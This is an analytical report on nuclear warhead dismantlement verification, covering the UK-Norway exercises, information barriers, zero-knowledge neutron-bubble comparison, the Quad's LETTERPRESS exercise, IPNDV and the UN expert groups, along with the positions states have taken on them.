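Britain began this research without Norway. In 1998 Tony Blair's government promised to develop ways of verifying cuts in nuclear weapons. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes and maintains British warheads, studied the problem for 18 months. Its scientists then took radiation measurements as colleagues dismantled Britain's retired Chevaline warheads. At the 2005 NPT review conference, Britain offered to work with any interested non-nuclear-weapon state.

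Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, attributes much of this to party politics. Blair's Labour Party had long been divided over nuclear weapons, and when Parliament voted in March 2007 to keep them, more than a quarter of Labour MPs opposed the government. Verification research gave ministers something to offer the sceptics. That June the foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said she wanted Britain to be a "disarmament laboratory". Plant doesn't think the motive was purely cynical, since the ministers in charge seem to have kept the weapons with some reluctance.

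The Norwegian researchers wanted to know how a country like theirs could increase confidence in another country's disarmament. NTI's *Innovating Verification* (2014) argues that taking part in the checking is the best reassurance a non-nuclear-weapon state can get, and that many other governments would accept the joint judgement of countries they trust. If that is right, a few well-trained countries could inspect on behalf of many. The group behind this argument included people from AWE, the Norwegian laboratories and VERTIC, so its view was not detached.

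The Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC), a non-governmental organisation in London, helped start the British-Norwegian talks in late 2006. Persbo and Bjorningstad recount that about 20 people from the two countries' institutes met in London the following March, and that VERTIC's researchers joined the technical discussions that followed. VERTIC became an independent observer once the exercises were under way. *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (Reistad, Burjan and colleagues, 2009), given at an NPT meeting, included observations by VERTIC's director, Andreas Persbo. In 2010 VERTIC published a separate account of the project, which according to the EastWest Institute compared it with earlier dismantlement studies. Other governments could therefore read about the exercises from an observer who worked for neither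 side, although VERTIC had helped launch the project.

### The 2009 exercise: following one bomb

According to Hoibraten (2011), a Norwegian participant, the UK and Norway began with the dismantlement of a single warhead, which they considered the easiest case. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), the two countries' paper for that year's NPT review conference, is the fullest record of their work.

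Britain and Norway invented two countries for the exercise. Torland, a nuclear-weapon state, invited Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons, to verify the dismantlement of one of its ten remaining "Odin" bombs. Norway played Torland and Britain played Luvania. Swapping their real roles let each team see the problem from the other side. It also reduced the risk of a leak, presumably because a British host could have revealed something about real British facilities by choosing what to hide. The exercise took place in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway, and the "bomb" contained cobalt-60, a radioactive source, in place of plutonium.

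The British inspectors visited in December 2008 to agree on what they could see, and returned in June 2009 for the dismantlement, which took several days. They worked under managed access, meaning they could enter sensitive areas only within agreed limits. The Norwegian hosts checked their identities, took away phones and watches, escorted them, and covered some objects with shrouds. The inspectors wrote on numbered notepads, which the hosts collected and read. The hosts supplied all the equipment used in the high-security area and operated it while the inspectors watched.

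The inspectors had to maintain a chain of custody, using seals, tags and surveillance to show that an item was the same one from step to step. Before work began, they had the dismantlement area swept for hidden radioactive material with gamma and neutron detectors. Using both made it harder to shield a hidden source. They then sealed the area and checked everything that went in or out. The hosts took the bomb apart out of the inspectors' sight and presented its core in a closed container at agreed points.

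At each of these points, an information barrier had to show a green light for the container that supposedly held the core. Every other container could leave only if an ordinary detector found no radiation from it. At the end, the inspectors had the area swept again. If the core's container passed and nothing else was radioactive, the hosts had not diverted the core.

The hosts supplied the seals, so they could have kept duplicates and swapped them. To prevent this, the inspectors mixed glitter into glue and put some on each seal, creating a random pattern that would be very hard to copy. They photographed the seals, photographed them again later, and flipped between the old and new pictures on their own computer, where any change in the pattern would stand out.

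Some of the problems in the exercise were practical. Seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. Shrouds covered tools that the hosts needed for the dismantlement, so the inspectors could neither seal the tools nor rule out that something was hidden underneath. The hosts also had too few staff, so at times the inspectors outnumbered them and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

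The British team reported a "high degree of confidence" that the declared objects had gone through the declared process. It could not confirm that the object was an Odin bomb, because the evidence fell short of proof: a few inspectors had seen the outer casing, the hosts had provided censored documents with serial numbers, and the green light had indicated the notional plutonium. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that a non-nuclear-weapon state could help with the chain of custody, but that its role in identifying the weapon was unclear.

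Even the finding of high confidence deserves some caution, because the two teams had grown friendlier as the work went on. In a second paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish confidence, a judgement based on evidence, from trust, a belief about the other side's intentions. They warn that inspectors can mistake one for the other.

### The 2010 exercise: a less helpful host

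The Norwegian site used in 2009 was not high-security, so the hosts could only simulate many of their security restrictions. In December 2010 the partners swapped roles, with Britain hosting the Norwegian inspectors in a low-security building at an Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) site. AWE's security staff set up checkpoints like those of a real weapons complex. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012) explains that the planners told the British team to put security first, to act as though it had little experience of inspections, and to respond to requests without volunteering anything.

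The Norwegians had the modest task of familiarising themselves with a building where a bomb would arrive for inspection and thinking about how to monitor it. In a day of negotiations, they asked for the building's drawings and GPS coordinates, details of the bomb's transport and the construction of its container, and a look at all ten bombs. The hosts refused most of this. They allowed two 75-minute visits, each with four inspectors, citing safety rules for explosives and radiation, but privately they also wanted small groups because these were easier to control.

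On the day, the Norwegians discovered that the 75 minutes included changing into protective clothing. They had taken "the facility" to mean the room with the container, while the hosts meant the whole building. Inside, they had to stay on marked walkways, and one inspector could approach the container to check its seals.

The inspectors left with a general idea of the building but could not tell what routes someone might use to remove material from it. Because they did not know how the container was made, they could not judge whether a host could defeat the seals or fool a radiation detector. They had met the visit's objectives but had little confidence in the results.

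| | June 2009 | December 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Mock weapons laboratory in Norway | Low-security building at an AWE site in Britain |
| Host | Norway | Britain |
| Inspectors | Britain | Norway |
| Task | Follow one bomb through dismantlement | Visit one building and consider how to monitor it |
| Host's attitude | Cooperative | Security first, nothing volunteered |
| Inspectors' confidence | High | Low |

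The partners concluded that a cooperative host can raise inspectors' confidence. That is probably true, but the two exercises also differed in their location, task and inspectors, and the planners had set out to make the second one difficult. Plant reports that Norwegian participants called the British exercise a turning point because it persuaded them that the security problems their British colleagues kept raising were real. This finding is more useful than the partners' conclusion, because a government that thinks secrecy is just an excuse is unlikely to accept limits on its inspectors.

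The exercises also left much of the difficult work untouched. Britain had been working with the United States on verification since 2000, though it did not say so publicly until Barack Obama's second term. In 2011 the two countries staged a monitored dismantlement in a working British nuclear facility, using a realistic mock-up with real fissile material and simulated explosives. They could do this because a 1958 agreement allows them to share nuclear weapon information, and the NPT does little to restrict exchanges between two nuclear-weapon states. Plant thinks the early work between Norway and Britain looks slight by comparison, and that it was valuable mainly because they were doing it together.

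### Who handles the equipment last

The host needs to know that an inspection device will not record or transmit secrets, and the inspectors need to know that nobody has rigged it to show a green light whatever is in the container.

Either side could check the measuring device by opening it, but whoever opens it last could also alter it. Suppose the inspectors bring a device they have checked. The host will want to look inside for a hidden memory chip, and could add a hidden switch while doing so. If the inspectors then check the device again, the host will have the same doubts as before. The problem gets worse after the measurement, because the device has handled data from a real weapon and the host will not want it to leave the site.

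Britain and Norway tried to reduce the problem by designing an information barrier together, and each country built a prototype of the shared design. Both sides knew what every part was for, so an extra component should have been easier to spot. They used standard commercial electronics in separate modules. Before use, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, then take the removed one away to examine it. Even after a measurement, they could in principle check every module except the data processor. The team also wrote the software in two programming languages to see which version was easier to check.

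The first version of the device recognised only cobalt-60. A later one tested whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. In autumn 2012 the team tried it on plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and then improved its accuracy. The device did not measure mass, and in 2009 there was nothing to compare such a measurement with, because the fictional declaration gave no mass for the bomb. Norway and the United Kingdom describe the device as a research tool that would be hard to use in a real inspection. They published the complete design in 2016 so that others could study it.

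Inspectors can use random selection to check equipment that the host has supplied. In the 2010 exercise, the hosts presented a batch of seals, and the Norwegian inspectors picked two sets at random. They took one set away and cut it apart to look for tampering. The hosts carried the other set, which was for use on the container, in a clear plastic bag while the inspectors watched.

Random selection helps protect the inspectors from rigged equipment. Suppose, for illustration, that the host supplies ten units, and the inspectors randomly choose one to use and five to take apart. If the host has rigged one unit, it has a 1 in 10 chance of being used. Rigging more units makes discovery more likely. With two rigged units, the chance that one is used and the other escapes testing is 2/10 × 4/9, or about 9 per cent. With three, the chance that one is used and the other two escape testing is 5 per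 cent. The method also protects the host, because the unit used near the weapon can stay on site.

But these odds hold only if taking a unit apart would reveal any tampering, and if the unit the inspectors chose is the one that reaches the container. In 2010 both teams lost sight of the chosen seals at some points before using them. A dishonest host could have switched them then, making the random choice useless.

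### Is the first object a real weapon?

Even with a perfect device and an unbroken chain of custody, inspectors could not be sure that the object they were first shown was a real warhead, a gap that the British inspectors found in 2009. A host could put some plutonium in a bomb casing with the right serial number. The information barrier would give a green light, and the seals would show that the same object had gone through every stage, so the inspectors would verify the dismantlement of a fake. Specialists call this the initialization problem.

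In the 1960s, American researchers tested whether inspectors could tell that material from a dismantlement line had come from a nuclear weapon. Plant describes this experiment, Field Test 34, which was part of a US programme called Project Cloud Gap. The researchers concluded that inspectors would almost certainly need to see some of the weapon's design. The NPT rules that out for inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons, such as Norway.

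The most promising way round this is to rely on where the object came from. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) suggests that inspectors choose a reference warhead from a weapon in active service, such as a deployed missile. A country that relies on its missiles has a strong reason to keep real warheads on them, and it would have to install any dummies before it knew which missile the inspectors would pick. If 5 of its 100 missiles carried dummies, the inspectors would have a 5 per cent chance of picking a dummy. If they took reference warheads from three missiles, the chance that all three were dummies would be about 1 in 16,000.

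The inspectors would then have to keep the warhead under seal from the missile to the measuring room. New START never let inspectors take a warhead away.

Provenance also helps less with weapons that have been in storage for years, like the fictional Odin bombs and many real short-range weapons. For these, inspectors would need documents they could link to measurements, or to observe over a longer period how the country makes, moves and services its weapons. Britain and Norway discussed the problem with 12 non-nuclear-weapon states and the United States at a London workshop in 2011. Some delegates thought inspectors would be more likely to gain confidence if they monitored more of a weapon's life than just its dismantling. That would require access to many more secret sites.

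### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Once inspectors have a reference warhead they believe is genuine, they still need to compare other warheads with it. Template matching does this by storing the reference warhead's secret radiation pattern in a machine, which brings back the question of who controls the machine. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the inspectors' detectors never contain the pattern. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

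Philippe and colleagues describe how an inspection could work using glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. When a neutron hits a droplet, the droplet can turn into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so they accumulate over several exposures. The tubes have no electronics that anyone could tamper with. Here is a simplified version with one reference warhead, one object to check and three tubes behind each.

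1. The two sides agree how many bubbles a tube should end up with. This is the number it would show if it faced the neutron source for the full time with nothing in the way. Suppose it is 1,000.
2. A real warhead blocks some of the neutrons. With the warhead in the way, the three tubes would gain 300, 700 and 500 bubbles. These figures are secret, and only the host knows them.
3. In private, the host preloads the tubes with the missing bubbles, which are 700, 300 and 500. It prepares two identical sets.
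4. The inspectors toss a coin to decide which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the other object.
5. The host exposes both objects to the neutron source, while each side uses its own instrument to check that the dose is right.
6. Both sides count the bubbles. If the objects are identical, every tube shows about 1,000, give or take the normal random variation of about 32 (√1,000).

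The inspectors learn nothing about the design from the result, because they could have predicted it before they arrived. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of such methods, compares the exposure to laying a photograph over its own negative, which leaves a uniform grey.

Suppose the second object is a fake that lets slightly more neutrons through, adding 400, 700 and 500 bubbles. With an honest preload, the first tube would show 1,100, which exceeds the target by about three times the normal variation. To hide this, the host could prepare a special set for the fake, with 600, 300 and 500. But the reference warhead still needs the honest set, and the inspectors flip a coin to decide which set goes with which object. Half the time the sets are swapped, and the first tubes show 900 behind the real warhead and 1,100 behind the fake. If the inspectors notice every mismatch, the host has a 1 in 1,024 chance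 of getting through ten rounds.

Real tests would miss some mismatches. Philippe and colleagues consider ten objects, one of them the reference, and a test that misses a mismatch 10 per cent of the time. The host's best plan is to present nine fakes, each with its own matching set of tubes. It escapes if the one honest set happens to go to the reference warhead, or if that doesn't happen but the test fails to notice:

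1/10 + (9/10 × 1/10) = 0.19

A second independent round would cut the host's chance of cheating undetected to under 4 per cent. Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because a mismatch shows the inspectors traces of the hidden pattern. An honest host that made a mistake in its preloads would face the same risk, which might worry a weapons laboratory more than anything the inspectors could do.

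Philippe and colleagues tested the principle at Princeton with two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a metal cover. They arranged the cubes in a reference pattern, placed seven preloaded tubes behind them and aimed for about 1,200 bubbles in each. An identical pattern gave a flat result apart from ordinary noise. They also tried four fakes. Reversing the pattern, adding a steel cube and removing one all produced unmistakable differences. Swapping one steel cube for aluminium was harder to detect. A genuine object would produce a deviation that large about once in 77 tests, so inspectors would probably want to repeat the measurement.

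This was only a test of the principle, with one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no uranium or plutonium. The method replaces the information barrier, but it shows only that objects match, so if the reference warhead were a dummy, identical dummies would all pass.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies the same branch of cryptography to declarations. It presents a software prototype that a country could use to prove that its warhead records comply with a treaty without revealing them. This could help inspectors keep track of warheads between visits, but they could not use it to determine whether an object in a container is a warhead.

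### The Quad and LETTERPRESS

In 2015 Britain and Norway joined the United States and Sweden in the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. The group's main early project was an exercise called LETTERPRESS, held over two weeks in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in eastern England. According to Plant, it was the first time the United States had worked with non-nuclear-weapon states on verification research.

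LETTERPRESS was more realistic than the British-Norwegian exercises. The teams worked in buildings once used for nuclear weapons and handled the empty cases of retired British WE177 bombs. The scenario was also closer to what governments might soon agree to. The inspectors monitored the withdrawal of warheads from deployment, which an arms control treaty could include long before anyone was ready to dismantle warheads under inspection.

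In the exercise's scenario, a multilateral body carried out the inspection. Benz, Allen and colleagues (2019), who had helped to run the exercise, report in *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* that this body succeeded and that countries with and without nuclear weapons contributed to its work. Four friendly governments had written the scenario together, so this was a fairly easy test. Still, one senior Swedish participant told Plant they had learned more in those two weeks "than in any other two weeks of my life".

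Plant is more doubtful about what the governments wanted from it. In 2019 he noted that they had given only general briefings on LETTERPRESS, whereas Britain and Norway had published detailed reports on their own exercises. The Quad had first promised other countries a model verification protocol, but by 2018 it was offering "model verification strategies", which sounds less like a draft treaty text. As an outside observer, Plant suspects that Britain and the United States were more comfortable with the vaguer wording. He also estimates that Britain spent £2–3 million a year on verification research, less than 0.1 per cent of the average annual cost of its nuclear weapons programme, which was due to exceed £40 billion over a decade.

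The partners had meant LETTERPRESS to be repeatable, but Plant thought the cost made that unlikely. The partners did hold another field exercise, which Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority, DSA, described in 2024. About 40 people took part, using a disused facility at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico to stand in for a site where a country makes and dismantles nuclear weapons. The inspectors tested continuous monitoring, rather than concentrating on single visits, to see whether they could detect the host secretly making new weapons or maintaining old ones.

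## The International Partnership and the UN expert groups: study without a mandate to inspect

Since 2014, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), which has 30 member countries, has worked on the same questions as Britain, Norway and the Quad. The United Nations has convened two groups of government experts on the subject and created a third, which is due to start work in 2027. These bodies may study verification and suggest methods, but none may inspect a real arsenal, hold a state's declarations of its weapons or judge whether a state has disarmed.

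### Thirty countries and a fictional arsenal

Rose Gottemoeller, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, announced the partnership on 4 December 2014, according to Ortiz's *International Partnership Updates on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*. The State Department set it up with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, which describes it as a public-private partnership.

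*International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024), a paper by Switzerland and the United States for the other NPT parties, has the fullest list of the Partnership's members. The only nuclear-armed members are the United States, Britain and France, which have about 46 per cent of the world's warheads. Half of the 30 countries belong to NATO, but Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria and the European Union also take part.

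No treaty gives the partnership a budget or any powers. Member governments host its meetings and organise many of its tests. Belgium's foreign ministry, for example, hosted a meeting in Brussels in June 2022. What gets tested therefore probably depends a good deal on which governments are willing to pay.

The work has had three phases. In phase I, from 2015 to 2017, the partners drew up a model of how a country would take a warhead out of service and dismantle it. In phase II, they studied how a country might declare its warheads and began testing methods in exercises. CBRNE Central reported that 89 people from 24 countries attended the phase's closing meeting in Ottawa in December 2019. Phase III began in 2020, with one group of experts considering inspections from the inspectors' side and another from the hosts' side.

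After two years the partners reorganised phase III around an imaginary nuclear-armed country called Ipindovia, which has 500 warheads. One working group assumes that Ipindovia has agreed to give them all up, and another that it has agreed to keep no more than 500. Verifying the limit is an open-ended task, because a country that keeps its warheads goes on moving them between bases, stores and repair plants for decades, and inspectors have to be able to recognise the permitted 500 each time.

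### Fourteen steps from the missile to the reactor

The phase I model divides a warhead's dismantlement into 14 steps, which fall into six groups. The first step is to remove the weapon from its missile or aircraft, as an NTI guide to the model explains. The last is "disposition", in which the country disposes of the nuclear material or puts it to civilian use, according to *Concepts for multilateral verification of reductions in nuclear weapons*, an article from Australia's foreign ministry.

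| Steps | What the host does | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Takes the warhead off its missile or aircraft, stores it and moves it to the dismantlement plant | That the warhead came from the declared place, and that tags and seals are intact after each move |
| 6–7 | Receives the warhead at the plant and moves it to the dismantlement area | That this is the same container, that it passes a radiation test behind an information barrier, and that the area is empty beforehand |
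| 8 | Separates the nuclear material from the explosives, out of the inspectors' sight | Everything that enters or leaves the area |
| 9–10 | Moves the parts out and stores them at the plant | That the nuclear material is in its declared container and nowhere else |
| 11–13 | Moves the nuclear material to long-term storage and then to a disposition plant | Tags, seals and cameras |
| 14 | Converts the material for disposal or civilian use | The quantity of material, by ordinary safeguards methods once it is no longer secret |

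The partners concentrated on steps 6 to 10, which they called the "basic dismantlement scenario". In IPNDV's *NPT PrepCom 2018 Side Event* (2018), a speaker explained that this scenario assumed no inspections before step 6. The speaker said the partnership defined dismantlement as separating a warhead's fissile material from its high explosives. By that definition, a country has dismantled a warhead even if it keeps the plutonium core intact. Steps 11 to 14 matter because the core could go back into a weapon until someone changes its form.

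The best evidence that a warhead is genuine is that inspectors chose it from a deployed missile, which they could do only at step 1. Starting at step 6 was practical, but it left out that evidence.

Evidence from step 1 is useful at step 8 only if the chain of custody between them is unbroken. Suppose each of the 14 steps carries a 1 per cent chance of an innocent mishap, such as a torn seal or a camera failure. The chance that a warhead gets through all 14 without one is 0.99¹⁴, or about 87 per cent. Of Ipindovia's 500 warheads, about 66 would have a gap in their records even if Ipindovia were honest. The inspectors could not treat every gap as cheating, but they would have to measure those warheads again, because a dishonest host would make its switches look like mishaps. A treaty would therefore need rules for accidents as well as for violations.

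Inspectors might also want to save time by measuring only some of the warheads. The number they need to measure depends on how much cheating they want to catch. The figures below assume that Ipindovia presents 500 objects for dismantlement, that the inspectors choose at random, and that their test detects every dummy they measure.

| Dummies among the 500 | Share of the total | Objects to measure for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one |
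|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 225 |
| 25 | 5% | 56 |
| 100 | 20% | 14 |

Each dummy would presumably mean a real warhead hidden somewhere else. If Fetter and Oelrich are right that a cheater might need as many as a hundred hidden weapons to gain anything, fourteen measurements would be enough. But if other countries insist on detecting as few as five, inspectors would have to measure nearly half the arsenal. The 14-step model cannot settle this choice, so the countries negotiating a treaty would have to make it. Russia and China emphasize this point in their objections to this kind of research.

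### Tests in Germany and Belgium

The partners first rehearsed steps 6 to 10 in June 2017, when members of the three working groups talked through them, according to IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*. Judging the process as it stood on paper, they concluded at the end of that year that "tough challenges" remained but that multilateral monitoring of a warhead's dismantlement "should be possible" without giving away secrets, NTI reported.

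France and Germany then tested step 8 in practice. They held the Nuclear Disarmament Verification exercise, or NuDiVe, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany in September 2019, and a second one in April 2022. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the two governments wanted to simulate how inspectors could confirm that nobody diverted nuclear material while the hosts dismantled a warhead behind closed doors. The inspectors had to work from outside the room, as the British team had in Norway in 2009.

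This approach has to detect the theft of part or all of a warhead's core, and an information barrier alone cannot do that. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of Ipindovia's warheads contains 4 kilograms of plutonium and that the device shows a green light for anything above 2 kilograms. The hosts could remove nearly 2 kilograms from each core and still get a green light. After four or five warheads they would have 8 kilograms, which is enough for a new bomb by the IAEA's measure, and after 500 they would have almost a tonne.

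To prevent this, the inspectors must also confirm that there is no plutonium in anything else, including tool boxes, waste drums and the hosts' clothing. NTI describes a Belgian-led measurement campaign that assessed techniques for detecting the presence or absence of nuclear material.

The absence of nuclear material is usually harder to establish than its presence, because a host can shield the material. About two centimetres of lead stop more than 99 per cent of the plutonium gamma rays that detectors commonly look for, but most of the neutrons pass through. To stop the neutrons, a smuggler would need a thick layer of hydrogen-rich material such as plastic, which would make the package large enough to attract attention. Highly enriched uranium is harder to detect. It emits very few neutrons, and half a centimetre of lead stops nearly all of the gamma rays most useful for detecting it.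 A detector that reliably finds plutonium at an exit could therefore miss uranium, and inspectors might have to open or X-ray every shielded package, which the hosts could refuse on security grounds.

Switzerland and the United States report that by the end of phase II the partnership had tested and refined a "toolkit" of methods in exercises and demonstrations. By 2024 they judged the toolkit substantial enough to verify the reduction and dismantlement of warheads, or a limit on their number. The Vienna Group of Ten, made up of eleven mostly European countries including several of the partners, praised NuDiVe in *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024).

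The participants made these assessments of their own work, and some parts of the toolkit are stronger than others. NuDiVe could test whether seals, searches and detectors work together around a closed room, but not whether inspectors would recognise a fake warhead, because the dismantlement was simulated. The three partners that have nuclear weapons did not agree to let the partnership inspect any of their weapons.

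### Why Russia and China stay outside

Russia and China attended phase I as observers, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Verifications of Nuclear Weapons Reductions*, but neither became a partner. Together they have about half of the world's nuclear warheads.

Russian specialists set out their doubts in a collection of articles from the PIR Center, a research institute in Moscow. Its contributors include Sergey Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, as well as a Swedish official and several independent experts. Most of the Russians accept that the partnership's work is useful and say they are ready to discuss it, but they warn against expecting too much. They argue that no verification system can suit every agreement, and that designing one without regard to the strategic situation will not bring negotiations any closer. They prefer the traditional order, in which governments design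 inspections while negotiating a binding treaty.

The participants answer that their projects fill the gap while there are no real disarmament talks. They say the work maintains the habits and skills of cooperation, builds confidence and could encourage governments to start negotiating again. The claim about skills is the most believable, because few people alive have inspected a nuclear weapons site and New START has produced no new inspectors since 2020. But there is little sign that the research has encouraged negotiations. In the partnership's first decade, the INF Treaty ended and the United States and Russia suspended their New START inspections, for reasons unrelated to a shortage of verification methods.

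China raises similar objections to Russia's but is less hostile to the research itself. In its 2025 views on a proposed UN group, China said that verification measures "cannot be developed away from the specific treaties", and that discussing verification is no substitute for disarmament. It also said the countries with the largest arsenals bear the main responsibility. China has done its own verification research and says it has learned a good deal about concepts and techniques. Its arsenal is smaller than Russia's or the United States', and it keeps the number of weapons secret, so it has more to lose than they do from declarations and access to sites, though it does not give this as a reason for its objections.

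### An uncertain fourth phase

Phase III was due to end in 2025. In their 2024 paper, Switzerland and the United States said that all the partners wanted to continue and hoped to launch a fourth phase in early 2026. It is unclear whether that phase has begun.

The partnership depends heavily on the United States, which founded it and was still helping to convene it when the paper appeared. The US government has since lost interest in this kind of forum, at least at the UN. In the United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025), the Trump administration said that the obstacle to disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements" but the refusal of Russia and China to engage in meaningful arms control. The administration was not talking about the partnership, and it added that it shared the goal of stronger verification. Still, its complaint would also apply to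 the partnership, which has spent more than ten years in conferences and working groups without Russia or China.

Other countries could continue the research without American leadership. France and Germany organised NuDiVe themselves, and the EU told the UN in 2025 that it welcomed the partnership's work. But they would lose access to American weapons experts, who have more experience of dismantling warheads than any other partner's experts. Outside the partnership, an Expert Panel on Nuclear Disarmament Verification will present six policy memos in Geneva on 10 December 2026, according to UNIDIR's *Exploring verification pathways* (2026).

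### What the UN's experts could agree on

Unlike the partnership, the UN expert groups included Russian and Chinese experts. But the groups were much more constrained, because they worked by consensus and any expert could keep a recommendation out of the final report.

The first group met in 2018 and 2019 with a mandate to consider the role of verification in nuclear disarmament. In its report, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts to consider the role of verification* (2019), the group agreed that verification is essential to disarmament, that the parties to each agreement would have to settle its role case by case, and that inspections must respect the NPT's ban on spreading weapons knowledge. These principles were sensible, but governments had accepted most of them for decades. The UN Disarmament Commission had said in 1988 that verification methods should depend on each agreement's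 scope and nature.

The second group met in 2022 and 2023, during the first years of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, when agreeing on any report was an achievement. According to the UN summary, the experts identified the main purpose of disarmament verification, stressed the value of confidence-building and of learning from past experience, and saw some use in continuing the work. The European Leadership Network's *The politics of nuclear disarmament verification* (2024) describes that purpose as enabling an evidence-based assessment of compliance, but the experts did not say who should make the assessment.

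They also could not agree on whether to develop verification methods before anyone negotiates a treaty that would use them, whether the UN should help more countries acquire the necessary skills, or whether it should set up a group of scientific and technical experts to carry on the work. On this last idea, the report only "recognized the amount of work done on the concept".

Governments have drawn opposite conclusions from the same report. The Vienna Group of Ten calls it "a solid conceptual basis for further practical work". The Russian Federation's *Российский вклад в доклад Генсекретаря ООН 80-й сессии ГА ООН*, a 2025 submission to the UN, argues that the disagreements recorded in the report prove there is no such basis. Russia is right that the report did not endorse a new group, but the experts did not rule one out, and the General Assembly, unlike the expert groups, can decide by majority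 vote.

### What states told the UN in 2025

Brazil and Norway led the effort to create the Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification. On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly asked the secretary-general for a report on how the UN might set up the group. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, then invited every member state to submit written views and attend three informal meetings.

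Switzerland supported the group as a timely and practical way to hold a structured technical discussion. Canada stressed that people in a world without nuclear weapons would need to live without fear of hidden stockpiles. All EU members had voted for the 2024 resolution.

China would accept a group but wanted the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating forum in Geneva, to authorise it, guide its work and decide whether to renew its mandate. The conference has not produced a treaty since the 1990s. It works by consensus, so China's proposal would have given every member a veto at each stage. China also wanted the experts to begin with the easier tasks and avoid creating any standard model that could bind future negotiators.

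Russia opposed the whole idea, arguing mainly that verification is part of the bargain in any treaty. A government might accept more inspections in return for deeper cuts, or fewer in return for a lower limit, and it does not want technicians to settle the inspection terms in advance. Russia also considers methods invented for imaginary treaties speculative and says no one should treat them as established practice.

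The tests that inspectors need depend on the treaty. New START's inspectors only had to count warheads, while a treaty to destroy warheads would require inspectors to spot dummies, so a group working before a treaty exists could waste years on the wrong test. But some tools would be useful under almost any agreement that covers warheads, including seals that nobody can copy and measuring devices that both sides trust. These tools also take a long time to develop. When the Trilateral Initiative ended after six years, nobody had yet built a working system for a real facility.

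The Group of Scientific Experts is also a good precedent for starting early. The Geneva disarmament conference set it up in 1976 to work out how a network of seismic stations could detect nuclear tests. The experts, who included Soviet scientists, ran international trials of the network in the 1980s and 1990s, and much of their design went into the test-ban treaty of 1996. The comparison is not exact, because a seismologist from Sweden could do this work without learning anything about how a bomb is made, while checking warheads risks exposing secrets about their design.

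Russia bases its sharpest objection on that difference. It argues that experts would need to know how countries design, store, move and maintain warheads to give useful advice on inspecting them, and that nuclear-weapon states cannot share this information with experts from other countries. In Russia's view, the group would therefore have to choose between a worthless "imitation" of verification and real work that risked leaking secrets.

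The choice is not always so stark, since Britain and Norway developed their information barrier together, apparently without revealing any weapon secrets. But the Russian objection is much stronger when inspectors need to confirm that the first object they see is a real warhead. To do that, they would probably have to see part of the design or take a warhead from active service.

Egypt voted for the group but questioned whether it was necessary. In *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the United Nations transcript of the debate, its delegate said that existing national and international experience, together with the IAEA, could already meet the need. He warned that nuclear-weapon states might use verification research as "an additional pretext to delay" disarmament. Britain's record gives this warning some support, because it researched verification throughout the period in which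 it abandoned its planned cuts and raised its stockpile ceiling. The research did not cause that decision, but it allowed ministers to point to work on disarmament while the arsenal stopped shrinking.

### The group that starts work in 2027

In October 2025, Brazil introduced the resolution to establish the group. Its delegate said in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) that the experts would not meet until 2027, so that the UN would pay nothing in 2026 and member states could discuss funding in the 2027 budget talks. The United States voted against the resolution anyway, citing the group's "extensive costs" at a time when the UN was short of funds.

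The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 170 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). That majority is unusually large for a resolution on nuclear disarmament. The same Assembly supported the 2017 ban treaty by only 119 votes to 45, a difference that arises partly because the new group requires very little of states.

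The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the text, which provides for 21 experts. The secretary-general will choose them from governments' nominees, but they will serve in a personal capacity, so nothing they say will commit their governments. They will hold four two-week sessions in Geneva and Vienna between January 2027 and September 2029. Their possible topics go well beyond the partnership's 14 steps.

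| Topic for the UN group | Place in the partnership's 14-step model |
|---|---|
| Declarations of weapons, at the start and as disarmament proceeds | None, though the partnership studied declarations separately in phase II |
| Removing deployed warheads | Start of the model |
| Dismantling warheads and storing their parts | Steps 6 to 13 |
| Converting nuclear material that has secret characteristics | Step 14 |
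| Destroying or converting the plants that make nuclear weapons | None |
| Placing nuclear material and facilities under safeguards | Step 14, for the material |
| Checking that a disarmed state's declaration of nuclear material is correct and complete | None |
| Delivery vehicles | None, apart from taking the warhead off |

The most valuable added topic is whether declarations are complete. The partnership has worked mostly on warheads that a country presents for inspection, but a country that wanted to cheat would keep some back. The UN experts could study how inspectors in South Africa reconstructed the country's uranium production and whether that method could work for a country with thousands of warheads. They would have to rely on published records, because the resolution does not require any state to open its archives to them.

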